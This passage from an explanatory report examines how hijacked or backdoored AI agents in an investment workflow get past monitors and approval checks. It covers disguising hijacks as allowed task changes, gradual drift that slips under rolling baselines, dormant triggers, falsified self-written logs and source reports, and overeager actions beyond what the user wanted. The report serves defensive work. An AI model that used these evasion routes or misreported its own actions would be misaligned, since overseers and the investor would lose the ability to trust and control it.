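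The check must therefore allow some changes, but an attacker can present a hijack as an allowed change. In Unit 42's test, the hostile research assistant described its extra instructions as processing requirements. A safer rule would let the remote agent propose changes to the task anchor, but only the investor could make them, either directly or through a policy set earlier. The research agent could then switch to another free news site without asking, but a purchase would need approval.

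### Slow drift and dormant backdoors

An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour gradually. Suppose the orchestrator has permission to make small trades, and a hijacker raises their average size by 2% a week. A monitor that compares each week with the previous month would detect little change, but after a year the trades would be almost three times as large. A monitor that used a fixed baseline would detect the increase, but it would also raise more false alarms as the investor's needs changed.

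Harm may also appear long after its cause. He et al. warn that a false entry in a ledger shared by several agents may cause no visible problem until a later round of work. Text planted in an agent's memory can also cause harm in a later session, as in the Trail of Bits demonstration, and Chu describes a case with a delay of weeks.

A backdoor is harmful behaviour built into a model that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. Runs from before then show no trace of it, so a detector trained on them would treat the agent as normal, but it could still catch the backdoor once it is triggered. For example, if the trigger makes a research agent attempt a trade, that action departs from both the task and the agent's history. But if the trigger only makes the agent's briefings favour one company, its recorded actions may not change.

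Chu's survey of research up to April 2026 found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger. The detection rates for TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry and AEGIS may therefore not hold for such attacks.

### Who records the actions

If a suspect agent writes its own log, it can omit a purchase or invent a reason for it. TraceAegis avoids this by reading a gateway's log, but it would miss any action that bypassed the gateway. AEGIS's kernel monitor is harder to bypass, but an attacker who controls the kernel could falsify its record.

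*Agent-Sentry* relies partly on the agent's own report of where each value came from. A hijacked agent could report the user as the source of an attacker's account number. To catch this, Agent-Sentry searches the outside text that the agent has read for the same value. An exact match exposes the false report, but the search could miss a value that the agent had reworded.

These systems monitor agents whose software or machines the operator controls. The investor's firm can record its own orchestrator's actions but not the research agent's, because A2A hides those. If the research company supplied a signed log, the signature would identify the signer but not show whether the log was complete. Hardware attestation of the recording software would make the log more trustworthy.

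### Pausing the task and asking a person

When a detector raises an alarm, the system can stop the agent before its next action. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes halting the agent, returning to the step before the error, and trying again. This works for a web search or a draft, but actions that the firm can't undo, such as trades, need a check before they happen.

For these, the software running the agent can pause the task and ask the investor for approval through the separate channel that Unit 42 recommends. This could be a phone notification or a fixed part of the application that the model doesn't write. If a hijacked model wrote the request, it could describe the purchase as a routine step in preparing the briefing. The software should take the details directly from the tool call, so that the investor sees an order for 10 shares and can refuse it.

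NIST's warning about people who approve requests without thinking applies here too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't show how often people approve harmful ones.

Some defences look better than they are because they leave most decisions to people. In a test with 38 harmless tasks, *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) found that three defences sent every task to a person for approval and another sent 67%. The paper's own system sent none and allowed 97.4% of the tasks. A fair comparison therefore has to count requests for approval as well as false alarms.

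Software can make fewer approval requests by asking a person only when an action fails a policy check. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this cut requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 compared with asking before every consequential action, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

Claude Code's auto mode goes further by letting a classifier decide most cases, and it asks the user if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's figures, which show a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and a miss rate of 17% for overeager actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The miss rate for hijacks could differ. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear.

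A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm only prompts a person to check the run. Based on Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on AgentDojo, and assuming a hijack rate of 2%, AlignmentCheck would flag about 55 of every 1,000 runs, and about 18 of those would be real hijacks. A person could review 55 runs much more carefully than 1,000, but would not see the roughly two hijacks that AlignmentCheck missed.

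The investor can also be misled before being asked to confirm a trade. If a hijacked research agent writes a biased briefing that persuades the investor to buy shares, the confirmation will correctly show that the investor wants the trade.
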